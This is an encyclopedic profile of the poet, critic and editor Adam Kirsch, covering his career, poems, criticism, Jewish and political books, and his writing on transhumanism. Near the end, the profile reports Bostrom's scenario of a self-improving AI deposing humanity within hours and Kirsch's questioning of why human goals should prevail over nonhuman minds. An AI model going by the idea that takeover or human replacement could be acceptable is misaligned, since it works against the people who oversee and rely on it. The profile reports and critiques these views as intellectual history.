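# Adam Kirsch: poet, literary critic and editor

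## Who is Adam Kirsch, and where has he worked?

Adam Kirsch, born in Los Angeles in 1976, is an American poet, literary critic and editor. He is a senior editor at The Atlantic, which announced his appointment on 28 October 2025. Before that he was an editor at Review, the weekend ideas section of The Wall Street Journal. He has published four collections of poems, a larger number of books of criticism and biography, and *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), a short book about people who expect or want a world without human beings.

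Jeffrey Goldberg, The Atlantic's editor in chief, introduced Kirsch to colleagues mainly as a writer. In the passages quoted in MediaPost's *'The Atlantic' Names Adam Kirsch As Senior Editor*, Goldberg mentions the excerpts the magazine ran from Kirsch's last two books, his essays for it on apocalypse stories and on the novelist Benjamín Labatut, his poetry and his university teaching. Goldberg doesn't specify in these passages which section or subject Kirsch would edit. His title of senior editor suggests that he commissions and edits other people's articles, much as he did at the Journal.

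Two profiles, the Academy of American Poets' *Adam Kirsch* and The American Scholar's *Adam Kirsch*, still list him at the Journal. Two podcast pages from 2026, the Hoover Institution's *Cosmic Loneliness And The Longing To Believe With Adam Kirsch* and Skeptic's *Why We Want to Believe in Aliens*, give his current post.

### Education and first jobs

Kirsch's father and grandfather both reviewed books for the Los Angeles Times. Kirsch started writing poems at 14 or 15. In *Adam Kirsch and the Role of the Poet-Critic* (2002), he told Garrick Davis that he began thinking about criticism a few years later, mainly because of the essays of T. S. Eliot, which shaped much of twentieth-century criticism. Some accounts instead say that he discovered Eliot before he started writing poems. In Prospect's *Critical thinking 1 Adam Kirsch*, a 2013 interview, he said he read the essays as an English major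 at Harvard in the mid-1990s. He was excited that Eliot treated a judgment about a poem as also a judgment about history, society and ethics. He did not share Eliot's politics or all of his tastes, and as a Jewish reader he had to reckon with Eliot's hostility to Jews.

Kirsch earned his BA in 1997 and became a summer intern at The New Republic, a Washington magazine of politics and the arts. When the assistant literary editor left at the end of the summer, the magazine offered him the job. He had a scholarship to Cambridge, but he reasoned that after a master's degree he would be looking for this kind of work, so he stayed, and he has never done graduate study. He also had what he called an "instinctive allergy" to literary theory, a philosophical style of reading that was then strong in English departments and is associated with Jacques Derrida, among others. He told Prospect that theory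 can be a way for the critic to take revenge on literature by rewriting the text in his own image.

As assistant literary editor, he worked alongside the critic James Wood and under Leon Wieseltier, who ran the magazine's literary pages for 31 years. Wieseltier let him write about poetry at length, and for the first couple of years he wrote about almost nothing else. The job also put him in touch with the magazine's contributors on philosophy, history and politics, and he says they made him feel he could write about those subjects too.

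He then moved to New York and became an editor at Lipper Publications, co-publisher of the Penguin Lives series of biographies. By the autumn of 2002, when his first book of poems appeared, he was freelance. He was also book critic of The New York Sun for a time, though many short biographies omit this. The Guggenheim Foundation's *Adam Kirsch* and Davis's *The Sharp Compassion of the Healer's Art* both confirm the post, and Davis places it after the assistant editorship. The American Scholar also lists him as a former literary editor, without dates. Princeton University gave him a Hodder Fellowship for 2004–5, and in 2007 he was a finalist for the Balakian citation, the National Book Critics Circle's award for reviewing.

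A staff or freelance critic like Kirsch has to form a view of an assigned book, and usually of the author's whole career, by a deadline. He reads as much of the author's own work as he can and generally skips what other critics have written, both because secondary reading has no natural end and because he doesn't want an existing debate to shape his reactions. He thinks it unfair to single out one weak book when most books are weak, so he reserves hostile reviews for writers whose reputation does harm. His example was the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, whose following he considered intellectually dangerous.

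Kirsch was a harsher critic early in his career. Davis describes the early essays as fair in manner and unsparing in their verdicts, most of which went against poets then considered major. The essays earned Kirsch a reputation and made him enemies while he was still in his mid-twenties.

### The poet-critic

Kirsch has said that during these years he wanted "first and essentially" to be a poet. A poet-critic is a practising poet who also judges other poets' work in print, as Matthew Arnold and later Eliot did. Kirsch gave Davis a much narrower definition in 2002. He said that most writing about poetry is publicity, teaching or literary history, which are all useful, but that criticism is "the assertion of a will and a vision about poetry". In his view, the poet-critic feels that poetry is essentially one certain thing and argues for it by showing how other kinds of poetry fall short.

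Broad taste is therefore a handicap. Seamus Heaney counts as a teacher because his essays explain what a poet is about and why Heaney likes him. Randall Jarrell fails the test because his mind was "too hospitable": he liked Robert Frost, Marianne Moore and William Carlos Williams, and explained why each was good. Philip Larkin, who wrote little criticism, comes closer. The model is Eliot, who was willing to say that Milton and Shelley were no good. Kirsch disagrees with that verdict, but he finds its injustice more enlightening than criticism that says Donne is good at one thing and Milton at another and that we should enjoy both.

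Kirsch argued that such a critic should be a poet because a critic who isn't may become the poet's rival. Unlike a poem, an essay about one does not stand on its own, so an ambitious critic who has written no poems is tempted to master the poem and put himself in the poet's place. A critic whose ambition rests on his own verse has less to prove, and his criticism can be provisional and even playful. Kirsch presented this as probable and allowed for exceptions.

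The theory fits some of Kirsch's own heroes badly. Lionel Trilling, the Columbia professor and critic about whom he wrote a book, wrote fiction but made his name with essays on the politics and morals of literature. Kirsch concedes that Trilling seldom said much about how a text works in detail. Kirsch also told Davis that he read Helen Vendler and Frank Kermode, both academics, with interest among contemporary critics. He could reply that they practise a different kind of criticism, but then he reserves only a small part of criticism for poets, and the theory looks mostly like a description of what he wanted to do at 26.

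Kirsch also expects less of criticism than he once did. In *The Plight of the Poet-Critic*, a review of Kirsch in Poetry, Carmine Starnino quotes an early Kirsch review as saying that "only criticism that aims to change poetry is worthy of the name". In 2013 Kirsch told Prospect that "criticism doesn't really change things, time is what changes things", and he attributed his earlier combativeness to youth.

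Poet-critics had become rare by the time Kirsch became one. In 1967 the critic Alfred Kazin still described the poet-critic, with some envy, as "right in the middle of the parade". Starnino blames the change on theory. English departments' new methods made criticism for the general reader look amateurish, and once the departments came to regard artistic merit as an ideological fiction, a poet who ranked other poets seemed to have a hidden interest. This explains the loss of standing inside universities better than it explains what happened in newspapers and magazines, where Kirsch's own account is more useful. He said in 2002 that general magazines gave poetry criticism very little room and that the specialist journals were self-absorbed, so it was hard to tell whether the press ignored the criticism because it was parochial or the other way round. In 2013 he added that paid openings were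 shrinking and that most critics would have to earn their living in another profession, probably academia.

Literary critics in general have lost ground, as poet-critics have. *Literary Lights* (2014), a notice of Kirsch's essays in the British magazine Standpoint, likened him and James Wood to Trilling and Edmund Wilson, who dominated American criticism in the mid-twentieth century, but doubted that any literary critic could now have their prestige. Kirsch partly agrees. He thinks Trilling's generation read literature politically because they had grown up arguing with Marxism, whereas readers now treat it as a personal interest or hobby. But he distrusts talk of a golden age, and he told Prospect that critics should keep treating literature as something that matters because it does matter to the people who care about it.

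### The New Republic again, Tablet and Columbia

By about 2009, Kirsch was back at The New Republic as a senior editor and was also writing a column for Tablet, an online magazine of Jewish news and culture, according to VQR's *Adam Kirsch*, a contributor's note from around that time. He was still a senior editor at The New Republic in early 2013, when PN Review published *An Interview with Adam Kirsch* (2013), and was by then a contributing editor at Tablet.

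The New Republic suited a critic with his interests. Jewish Journal's *What will New Republic exodus mean for American Jewish thought?* (2014) describes the magazine as a successor to Partisan Review and Commentary, the mid-century journals that had published Jewish public intellectuals. Partisan Review was the centre of the New York intellectuals, the circle of critics to which Trilling belonged. Kirsch admired them, and he taught a seminar called "The New York Intellectuals" at Columbia, Trilling's university, where he worked in the American Studies programme from 2010. Other seminars covered American Jewish literature and writing about September 11th.

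Kirsch left the magazine in a mass resignation in December 2014. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, had bought it in 2012, and its editor, Franklin Foer, resigned after discovering that Hughes had already hired a new editor. Wieseltier resigned too, and *After shake-up, New Republic staffers resign en masse* (2014), a Politico report, lists Kirsch among nine senior editors who followed them. Around 60 per cent of the people on the masthead left. Several of them named Tablet, where Kirsch already worked, as the most likely new centre for the Jewish writing that The New Republic had published.

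In 2012 he had begun his largest undertaking for Tablet, a weekly column on Daf Yomi, the practice of reading one page of the Talmud (the central collection of rabbinic law and commentary) every day, on a shared worldwide schedule that takes about seven and a half years. Kirsch was not a Talmud scholar, and he wrote as someone finding his way through the text. Unlike reviewing, the column required him to write about whatever pages came next, whether or not they suited him. He was still writing it when he told Morten Høi Jensen, in *Zones of Independence* (2019), that his motive was less religious than a wish to know what his ancestors had been reading for two thousand years.

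Columbia gave him a second role in 2015, as programme coordinator at its Institute of Israel and Jewish Studies. By the following spring he was directing the master's programme in Jewish Studies, though he had no graduate training himself. He was a judge for the 2013 Pulitzer Prize in poetry, and in 2016 he won a Guggenheim Fellowship, a grant for mid-career scholars and artists, in general nonfiction. Columbia University's *Two Columbia Faculty Members Awarded Guggenheim Fellowships* reports that he meant to use it for archival work on an edition of Trilling's letters, which he later published.

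### The Wall Street Journal and The Atlantic

Kirsch joined The Wall Street Journal some time between the spring of 2016 and May 2019. The notices of his Guggenheim award from the foundation, Columbia and Tablet (*Adam Kirsch awarded Guggenheim Fellowship for nonfiction*) list his other posts but not the Journal. Jensen, who interviewed him in 2019, wrote that he "now works as an editor" at the Journal.

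The Journal is best known for business news, but its weekend Review section publishes essays on history, science, books and politics. A memo about another appointment gives an idea of an editor's work there. It said that Adam Horvath, who became a senior editor of the section in 2017, would be "helping commission and edit pieces" and developing new features, as Roush (2017) reported in *WSJ names Horvath as senior editor of Review section*. Kirsch also wrote for the paper, including a December 2023 essay titled "Is It Time to Retire the Term 'Genocide'?" The paper has a much wider readership than a literary quarterly, so a writer on an abstract question cannot assume that readers have read the books under discussion.

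By the spring of 2021 he was also poetry editor of The New Criterion, a conservative monthly arts magazine. James Panero gives him that title in *New podcast Adam Kirsch on getting poetry* and credits him as lead editor of the magazine's special poetry section that April. He still had the title in October 2024, when he gave a reading at the offices of a religious magazine, advertised in First Things' *A Night of Poetry with Adam Kirsch*. The New Criterion had already awarded his first collection its poetry prize, and even the unfriendly reviewer in The Nation's *Prosaic Judgments* credits it with helping to launch his career.

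In 2025, two months before it appointed Kirsch, The Atlantic also hired Emily Bobrow from the Journal as a senior editor, according to Roush (2025), in *The Atlantic hires WSJ's Bobrow as senior editor*. Bobrow was a features editor at the paper and had earlier written a weekly profile column for Review. The Atlantic had published Kirsch's review of a new translation of Chekhov's plays in July 1997, the summer he left Harvard. He has continued to publish books since joining the magazine, including *We Want to Believe* (2026), on why so many people now think that aliens exist.

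## What has he written as a poet and critic, and how was it received?

Kirsch writes formal verse, which has a regular metre and often rhymes. Most American poets of his generation write free verse, which has no regular metre. John Palattella, the hostile reviewer in The Nation, called Kirsch the "intellectual offspring" of the New Formalists, a small group of poets and critics who defended metre and rhyme in the 1980s.

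Kirsch usually writes in iambic pentameter, a line of ten syllables with a stress on every second one. Two lines about Philip Larkin, from his second collection, show how he varies it: "There was no purer genius: philistine, / Uncompromising, foul mouth stuffed with rust." The first line follows the pattern strictly. In the second, "mouth" is stressed where the metre has an unstressed syllable, so three stressed words ("foul mouth stuffed") come together and slow the line just as the description turns ugly. "Philistine" rhymes with "pristine", Kirsch's word two lines earlier for the freshness of a genius's perceptions, and "rust" only half rhymes with "last". Carmine Starnino, who quotes the lines in Poetry, thinks the rhymes deepen the grimness.

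### Four books of poems

*The Thousand Wells* (2002), which won the New Criterion Poetry Prize, contains 31 poems in many traditional forms, including sonnets, ballad stanzas and odes after Horace. Kirsch treats Central Park as a modern Arcadia, writes about Jewish history, and devotes one of the book's four parts to love. In *Designed for a Lifetime of Becoming*, Sunil Iyengar considers "A Love Letter" the best poem. In the poem, the verb in "I love you" is clear, but the two pronouns are mysterious. Publishers Weekly, reviewing the book in 2002, found the diction elevated "but not above humor", and quoted a poem called "Zoloft" that imagines misery disappearing as polio did.

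Even Iyengar, who admired the book, noticed archaic word order and a shortage of concrete images. Ken Tucker was more critical in The New York Times Book Review. He thought rhymes such as "glosses" with "colossus" were stilted and that Kirsch's technical skill worked against the tenderness he was trying to express.

Kirsch wrote most of *Invasions* (2008) in the sixteen-line sonnet form that George Meredith devised for *Modern Love*, his Victorian sequence about a failing marriage. Many of the poems concern terrorism and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. In one, he attends the City Opera four days after the September 11th attacks. A thin coat of ash lies on the stone outside, and he realises that he is breathing in the people whose photocopied faces are on the missing-person posters. In another, he compares the shoppers at a Massachusetts outlet mall with the congregation of Jonathan Edwards,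 the eighteenth-century preacher, and decides that little has changed. In *Beyond Formalism*, the reviewer for The New York Sun, where Kirsch had been book critic, took this sense of continuity as a rejection of the modernist idea that human character changed in the early twentieth century. According to Publishers Weekly, many readers had considered Kirsch's first book apprentice work, but *Invasions* came far closer to the ideals in his criticism.

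Starnino and the critic Langdon Hammer each reviewed *Invasions* together with Kirsch's essays of the same year, but they disagreed about how the poems sound. Starnino heard "slow-moving syntax, balky lines" and a large debt to Robert Lowell's *History*. He thought this debt had helped Kirsch by making him more anxious and less neat, and he called the line "Things were not wrong inside, but all around" as memorable as language gets. Hammer, in The New York Times Book Review, found the pentameters smooth and never surprising. He called the poems "cautious and rueful" and found Kirsch's brooding on the end of things as predictable as his metre.

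The lines on Larkin support Starnino's view. Hammer's complaint fits the outlet-mall poem better, because there Kirsch has a conclusion to reach and the verse lets him reach it easily. The two reviews are also more alike than their verdicts suggest. Starnino complained that Kirsch forces words into odd positions to get a rhyme, drifts towards antique phrasing, and pads his sentences to fill a "cookie-cutter form".

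Kirsch's third collection, *Emblems of the Passing World: Poems after Photographs by August Sander* (Other Press, 2015), contains 46 poems on 46 portraits. Sander was a German photographer who set out in the 1920s to record his society by occupation and class. In the introduction, quoted in Laura Marris's review, Kirsch writes that the photographs show how we will look to posterity, "as types, when we stubbornly insist on experiencing ourselves as individuals".

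The reviewer for the Washington Free Beacon, who considers Kirsch one of the best critics now writing, thought that his poems about Sander's photographs too often treated people only as types. "Match-seller" is a single sentence about a destitute man who sells matches so that the rich can think of him as a kind of businessman. The man in the photograph is young, disabled and warmly dressed, and he looks at the camera with suspicion. Sander took the picture in 1927, when educated Germans were debating whether people like him should be allowed to live, but Kirsch does not address this. The reviewer's favourite was "Farmer Sowing", in which cities burn and governments fall while a farmer goes on casting seed. Kirsch's method suits the match-seller badly, but it works for the sower, who can stand for something permanent without losing much.

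*The Discarded Life* (2022) is a memoir of Kirsch's Los Angeles childhood in forty numbered sections of blank verse, or unrhymed iambic pentameter. Milton used the form for *Paradise Lost* and Wordsworth for *The Prelude*, his long poem about the growth of his own mind. Kirsch uses it to write about Atari, *Sesame Street* and the jokes that older children made about the Challenger disaster. At Hebrew school, where the names of the death camps hang on the walls, he concludes that "God's not real, but being murdered is". During the 1992 riots, he wakes to find ash on the lawn and knows it will wash off with a garden hose.

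The reviewer in The New York Review of Books found the book most persuasive in the early sections, where Kirsch sets mass-produced memories in a solemn metre. After he leaves for college, "starchy aphorisms" such as "Childhood is a long and restless sleep" replace many of the stories. Leslie Monsour (2022), in *I See the City Not as It's Become*, had only small complaints and used her review to answer Hammer. She asked whether he was objecting that Kirsch used his craft too well, and saw no reason to disorient readers with awkward line endings. Her defence is more convincing for this book than for *Invasions*, because unobtrusive lines make a story easier to follow and Kirsch no longer has to distort his sentences to rhyme.

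### Confession as craft

As a critic, Kirsch applies the standard he tries to meet in his own poems. He sees a poem as something made, so the poet's suffering doesn't count in its favour until the poet has given it form. He developed this view at length in *The Wounded Surgeon* (2005), a study of Robert Lowell, Elizabeth Bishop, John Berryman, Randall Jarrell, Delmore Schwartz and Sylvia Plath.

Several of these poets are usually called confessional. The critic M. L. Rosenthal coined the term in a 1959 review of Lowell's *Life Studies*, which he described as a series of rather shameful personal confidences. Kirsch thinks the term is "a bad metaphor" because people confess to relieve their guilt, while these poets used their lives as material. Publishers Weekly's notice of *The Wounded Surgeon* quotes his claim that "their primary motive was aesthetic". The book's title comes from Eliot's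 "East Coker" and suggests a patient who operates on himself with a surgeon's detachment.

Eliot had argued that a poet should convey emotion through an "objective correlative", an outward object or situation that produces the feeling in the reader. Kirsch argues that the confessional poets found their correlatives in their own marriages and breakdowns, and so adapted Eliot's theory even as they seemed to rebel against it. He admires Lowell for breaking up a fully developed style when it could no longer express what he needed to say, and calls this commitment the only morality in art. Garrick Davis wrote in Contemporary Poetry Review that the book's boldest judgment concerns Schwartz. Kirsch credits Schwartz as the first of the group to make dignified and complex poetry out of childhood griefs, and claims that his masterpiece is *Genesis* (1943), a verse epic that was long out of print.

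Michiko Kakutani praised the book in The New York Times as "eloquent and very astute", and liked how Kirsch moved between close reading and biography. The poet David Lehman, in The New York Times Book Review, found a few valuable readings but a flawed thesis and "a mess of missed opportunities". Palattella also attacked the thesis, arguing that Kirsch treats modernism as if it were the New Criticism, the academic school that turned some of Eliot's ideas into rules. In 1934 the young Bishop used Eliot's best-known essay to argue that each new event alters everything before it. The Eliot she drew on is much less rigid than the one Kirsch describes her escaping. This is a good objection to Kirsch's history of the period, but it doesn't address his claim about what makes a confessional poem succeed.

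Danielle Chapman, in Poetry Magazine's *Eight Takes* (2005), agreed with Kirsch that a poem is art when it uses a life as material, but not when it pleads for the reader's sympathy. She rejected the "cold-blooded bottom line" that great art must often take precedence over life, whatever the cost. Some of these poets killed themselves, and she did not think Kirsch had shown that the poems "were good enough to die for". Chapman also reports that he presents Plath's suicide as the ultimate success of her aesthetic. That passes judgment on Plath's life, which makes it hard for him to reply that judging a finished poem commits him to no view of how the poet should have lived.

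*The Modern Element* (2008) collects 27 of his reviews. In the introduction, quoted in PN Review's *on The Modern Element* (2008), Kirsch says that Matthew Arnold took being modern to mean "the achieved mastery of complexity", while Eliot took it to mean surrendering to complexity. He blames Eliot's view for much bad poetry since. Hammer called the book's arguments "narrow and formulaic", but Starnino pointed to essays nobody would have predicted, including a fair-minded one on Allen Ginsberg.

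### Why Trilling Matters

Lionel Trilling (1905–75) taught at Columbia for four decades and was the first Jewish member of its English faculty. *On Why Trilling Matters* (Toronto Review of Books, 2012) describes him as a reluctant academic who published most of his essays in small magazines like *Partisan Review*. The other New York intellectuals were mostly Jewish, like him, and on the left. Many were former Marxists who had turned against Stalin. The group argued about communism and modernist literature with equal intensity.

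As a young man, Trilling believed that literature should serve the communist cause, but by the time of *The Liberal Imagination* (1950) he believed nearly the reverse. In *Why Trilling Matters* (2011), Kirsch places that book between the Americans still making excuses for Stalin and Senator Joseph McCarthy's anti-communist campaign. Trilling was a liberal, but he thought liberals had become too sure of themselves, and he wanted critics to remind them of "variousness and possibility" and of "complexity and difficulty". Novels could do this because they show mixed motives and the dangers of acting on good intentions. Kirsch calls this awareness a "homeopathic cure" for liberalism's problems.

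In *Why Trilling Matters* (2011), Kirsch concedes several points to people who doubt that Trilling was a great critic. Unlike Wilson, Trilling did not introduce important new writers, and he neither revised literary history nor founded a school. But Kirsch argues that Trilling's essays "belong to literature itself". Like poems, he says, they dramatise the writer's inner experience, and they give readers less a set of findings than an example of how "to create one's self through and against the books one reads".

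The word "against" is important because Trilling held that a reader forms his character by struggling with great books, and a struggle requires resistance. A reader who struggles with Henry James meets judgments about people that he may not share, and has to work out what he believes. Kirsch had made the same claim for criticism in general in The New York Times Book Review at the start of 2011. Spencer Dew's review, also titled *Why Trilling Matters*, quotes him as saying that serious criticism shows "a mind working out its own questions", and that reading can be "a way of making one's self, one's soul". In the Book Review piece, Kirsch also wrote that argument was "only the form of criticism, not the substance". Nine years earlier he had defined criticism as the assertion of a will.

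Kirsch thinks Trilling's example is still needed because people now treat culture like any other commodity, to take or leave according to taste. In the last chapter he contrasts Trilling with Susan Sontag, who in the 1960s called for an "erotics of art" in place of moral interpretation and welcomed a single culture that mixed popular and high art. Gerald R. Russello (2011) writes in *Heroic Reader* that Kirsch thinks this led people to choose art as they choose brands, to show others who they are rather than to become someone else. Kirsch doesn't expect most people to read like Trilling, but he insists that "readerly heroism is always a possibility for those who believe in it".

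Nicholas Nardini raised the most damaging objection in *The Tigers of Wrath*, published in Open Letters Monthly. He wrote that if Trilling offers an experience, we could read novelists instead. He argued that Trilling's reputation has to rest on the interest of his own opinions, because Trilling spent his life in criticism and cared above all about what an author wanted and believed, and that Kirsch pays these opinions too little attention. Nardini also noticed that praising Trilling for the experience of reading him comes close to Sontag's way of praising art. Dew found the talk of heroism somewhat self-important and suspected that critics who praise Trilling portray him partly in their own image.

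Kirsch has a partial answer to Nardini, since following an argument closely is itself an experience, and one that few novels provide. But then it matters whether the argument is good, and Kirsch needed to say more about that in the book. He makes a better case for reading seriously than for reading Trilling in particular.

### The Global Novel

*The Global Novel* (2017) covers a wider field than Trilling's critics and novelists, who were mostly American or European. It is the first of three short books Kirsch has written for Columbia Global Reports. Nicholas Lemann, its director, praises him in the letter introducing *We Want to Believe* for finding the salient themes in a daunting range of material.

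Kirsch takes up a practical problem for novelists. A novel needs particular people in a particular place, but much of what now shapes a person's life happens far away. He argues that the global novel is a perspective a writer can bring to any setting, not a separate genre. The characters may never leave home, but they understand their lives as connected to lives elsewhere.

He discusses eight novelists: Orhan Pamuk, Haruki Murakami, Roberto Bolaño, Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, Mohsin Hamid, Margaret Atwood, Michel Houellebecq and Elena Ferrante. They solve the problem in different ways. Adichie's *Americanah* and Hamid's *The Reluctant Fundamentalist* each follow a migrant who sees the United States from outside and eventually goes home. In *2666*, Bolaño connects a group of European literary scholars with the murders of hundreds of women in a Mexican border city. Atwood's *Oryx and Crake* and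 Houellebecq's *The Possibility of an Island* are global in another sense, because both imagine the human species giving way to an engineered successor.

Kirsch defends such fiction against the charge that writing for the world makes it bland, which the novelist and translator Tim Parks had made in a 2010 essay, "The Dull New Global Novel". Parks argued that a writer who expects immediate translation has a reason to leave out wordplay and local references that foreigners would miss. Ferrante is the best evidence for Kirsch's side. Her Neapolitan novels stay close to one poor neighbourhood, and the difference between dialect and standard Italian matters throughout, yet they have sold in huge numbers abroad. Murakami's plain style, which is easy to translate, gives Parks more support. But eight admired writers can't settle the matter, because Parks was describing a pressure on novelists in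 general, and the books it harms most are unlikely to appear in a critic's selection of the best.

### The Jewish and political books

Kirsch wrote a short life of Benjamin Disraeli, the Victorian prime minister and novelist of Jewish birth, in 2008. The more ambitious *The People and the Books* (2016) introduces eighteen classics of Jewish literature, from the Bible to Sholem Aleichem's stories of Tevye the dairyman. Kirsch uses them to follow how Jews thought about God, the Torah, the land of Israel and their own identity. *The Blessing and the Curse* (2020) continues the story through the twentieth century.

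His political writing has been far more contentious. His 2023 Journal essay on the word "genocide" caused a dispute during the war in Gaza. In *On Settler Colonialism* (2024), he examined a term scholars use for societies such as Australia and the United States, where newcomers came to replace the native population and not merely to rule it. Kirsch argues that the idea has hardened into an ideology and that it misdescribes Israel. He says that most early Zionists arrived as refugees, that Israelis, unlike the French in Algeria, have no mother country to return to, and that Jews are indigenous to the land. He adds that the ideology has little appeal for indigenous peoples because it does nothing to improve their situation.

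Kirkus Reviews credited him with moral rigour but faulted him for "leaving out half of the equation". His point about Algeria is a serious one for anyone who thinks Israelis could simply leave. His other points are about who the newcomers were and why they came. A critic can accept them all and still object that a Palestinian family driven out in 1948 lost its home whether refugees or colonists took it.

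## How did he come to write about transhumanism, and what did he conclude?

Transhumanism is the view that technology should carry people beyond human limits such as ageing, death and the body. Kirsch wrote about it in The Wall Street Journal in June 2020, and more fully in *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023). He had attacked the spread of computing in literary study in 2014, but he doesn't connect that criticism to his later writing on transhumanism. When City Journal interviewed him about the book, he mentioned neither the 2014 essay nor the 2020 one. He said he was "really a humanist" and not a science writer, and that his real subject was what beliefs people might put in the place of religion as it declines.

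### From English departments to the pandemic

The digital humanities are a loose group of projects that use computers to study literature, history and art. In The New Republic's *Technology Is Taking Over English Departments* (2014), Kirsch accepted the value of putting manuscripts online but objected to the claim that computers would change what it means to understand a book. His fairest test of that claim was the work of Franco Moretti, who used a program to analyse the titles of 7,000 novels published in Britain between 1740 and 1850. Over that period, the average title shrank from between fifteen and twenty words to six. Kirsch thought the study was about as good as the field got, but still not very exciting. Scholars already joked about long eighteenth-century titles, and Moretti needed his own knowledge of literary history to explain why they disappeared.

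Two digital humanists had promised that software could apply a theory to a text in seconds. Kirsch replied that the experience of thinking is the substance of a humanistic education, so a student gains nothing by handing it to a machine. He had admired a similar idea in Trilling, who believed that a reader forms himself by struggling with books. He also disliked the sales talk, in which "a future is constructed as though it were being discovered", and he told humanists to resist the "tech tsunami". Transhumanists appear in the essay only in a list he quotes of people who work under the name of digital humanities.

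Burdick, Drucker and three colleagues replied in *The Immense Promise of the Digital Humanities*, accusing him of mistaking English studies for the humanities as a whole. Schnapp, one of the five, later summed up their case by saying that technology, whether a scroll, a printed book or a database, has always been part of humanistic inquiry. Kirsch had already granted that scholars use tools. He doubted that a new tool changes the nature of knowledge, and the history of earlier tools doesn't settle that question.

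He turned to transhumanism during the first months of Covid-19. Kirsch (2020) argued in *Looking Forward to the End of Humanity*, published on 20 June, that the pandemic could speed up the movement. He thought people who had just learned how fragile their bodies were would be more open to the idea that technology could abolish illness and death. Lockdown had also moved school, worship and parties online. He thought activities that move online seldom move back, though most of these later did.

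His warning about inequality has lasted better. During lockdown, people who worked with words, images and numbers could stay at home, while people who stocked shelves, delivered parcels or nursed the sick risked infection. Kirsch imagined this division deepening until a "virtual elite" lived behind screens and an "embodied working class" served it. He compared the arrangement to the draft in the American Civil War, when a man with money could pay a substitute to serve in his place.

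Much of the essay's material reappears in the book, including the Transhumanist Declaration of 1998, Google's anti-ageing company Calico and the hope of copying a brain into a computer. The main addition is a second group of thinkers, who object to almost everything the transhumanists favour.

### Two ways to welcome the end

The second group believes that humans have ruined nature and should welcome their own disappearance, a view Kirsch calls Anthropocene antihumanism. "Anthropocene" means an era in which humans are the main force shaping the planet, though not all geologists accept the term.

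Most environmentalists want to protect nature at least partly for people's sake. In *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, an Atlantic article adapted from the book, Kirsch notes that even Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* helped inspire the modern movement, accepted that people may use pesticides. The antihumanists have lost hope of reform because the damage comes not only from vices like hatred and violence, which people could try to correct, but also from wanting comfort, prosperity and children. To them, having children looks like taking something irreplaceable from other species and from future people, so human flourishing is no longer simply good.

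The people he discusses draw different conclusions from this. Paul Kingsnorth, a British writer who helped start the Dark Mountain group, wants industrial civilisation to end. The South African philosopher David Benatar argues that being born is a harm and that people should stop reproducing. Patricia MacCormack, an Australian philosopher, regrets that plague and war have not already wiped out humanity.

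Transhumanists are much more cheerful. For them, early extinction would be a disaster, because ours may be the only intelligent species in the universe and the mind could die with us. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the odds of humanity destroying itself in the next hundred years at about one in six. But human bodies need air, food and water, which rules out travel to other galaxies, and human brains can think only so fast. In *The End Is Only the Beginning*, another extract, published in The American Scholar, Kirsch writes that transhumanists think we should disappear "by climbing instead of falling" and leave the future to better successors.

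Antihumanists think the universe needs no minds to have meaning, while transhumanists think it needs minds, but not necessarily human ones. In Kirsch's account, both imagine worlds "from which we have disappeared, and rightfully so".

Charles T. Rubin, in his New Atlantis review *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* (2023), agrees that the two views converge but denies that the idea is new. In 1994 he had already called the robot future and the deep ecologists' wild future two sides of the same coin. Other reviewers thought Kirsch had grouped together views that differ. Kidd, in *The Revolt Against Humanity by Adam Kirsch*, asks whether the antihumanists mean the end of humankind or only the end of a wasteful, carbon-burning way of life. Kirsch's reviewer in The New York Review of Books, who has written books on transhumanism and on apocalyptic anxiety, objects to the inclusion of philosophers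 who merely deny that people rank above other objects. He suggests that they no more want us dead than Buddhists do. These complaints are fair, because many members of this large and varied movement want something milder than a world without people.

### From mind as information to a successor

The transhumanist route to such a world starts with the idea that a mind is a pattern of information. The inventor Ray Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist", meaning that he takes such patterns to be the fundamental reality. If a mind is a pattern in a brain's neurons, the same pattern in silicon would be the same mind. To upload a person, engineers would need a scanner that could record the state of every synapse (a junction between neurons) and a computer that could imitate a brain. The uploaded person would no longer depend on a body.

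In *A World Beyond Us*, the philosopher Cooper (2023) says Kirsch is too quick to accept this, arguing that we cannot even imagine human thoughts and moods apart from a body that is active in the world. Kirsch's writing makes it hard to tell how much he accepts. In The Atlantic he says that the upload will be "for all intents and purposes, a human mind", but the passage mostly reports what transhumanists believe. He also quotes the neuroscientist Randal Koene's promise that people could keep backups of themselves, without mentioning the obvious difficulty that two backups running at once can't both be the person who went into the scanner.

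Uploading would preserve particular people, whereas artificial general intelligence, an AI able to learn any subject rather than just a narrow task, might replace them. Such an AI could learn to design AI and so improve itself, and each improved version could do the same faster. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it reasonable to worry that such an AI could depose humanity "over the course of an hour or two", before its makers knew what had happened.

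Most writers on the subject go on to ask how to prevent an AI takeover, but Kirsch asks why human goals deserve to prevail. A takeover would be bad for the people alive at the time, but a world of nonhuman minds might contain less cruelty and waste. He also suggests that our preferences might not count. God gave people free will and so lost the right to step in when they made mistakes, and we might be in the same position towards a machine. Kirsch doesn't choose between these possibilities. The comparison with God works only if the machine has a will of its own, and Kirsch would need to see that demonstrated, since he thinks today's chatbots have no mind. The two cases also differ because a machine could endanger us, while people can't endanger God.

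His best illustration of the movement's ambitions is Bostrom's estimate of how fast a computer could run if it were built from all the matter and energy we could ever reach. Transhumanists call this matter and energy the "cosmic endowment", and some want to turn it into "computronium", a half-joking name for any material that can run programs. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that such a computer could perform at least 10⁸⁵ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, performed about 10¹⁷, so the imagined machine would be about 10⁶⁸ times as fast.

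Kirsch thinks the arithmetic makes the project seem rational and measurable but "hardly" hides that it is religious, and he compares it to the Hindu belief that the individual soul is identical with the world-spirit. But the openly religious phrase he quotes, "the ultimate destiny of the universe", is Kurzweil's. Bostrom's figure is an estimate of capacity, and saying that anyone ought to use that capacity is a further step. Kirsch has better evidence for that step elsewhere in the same extract. In 2002 Bostrom listed among the risks to our existence a future in which humanity survives but achieves only a minuscule part of what it could have. Because he counts that outcome as a catastrophe, he does think we owe the universe something.

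### A sacrifice

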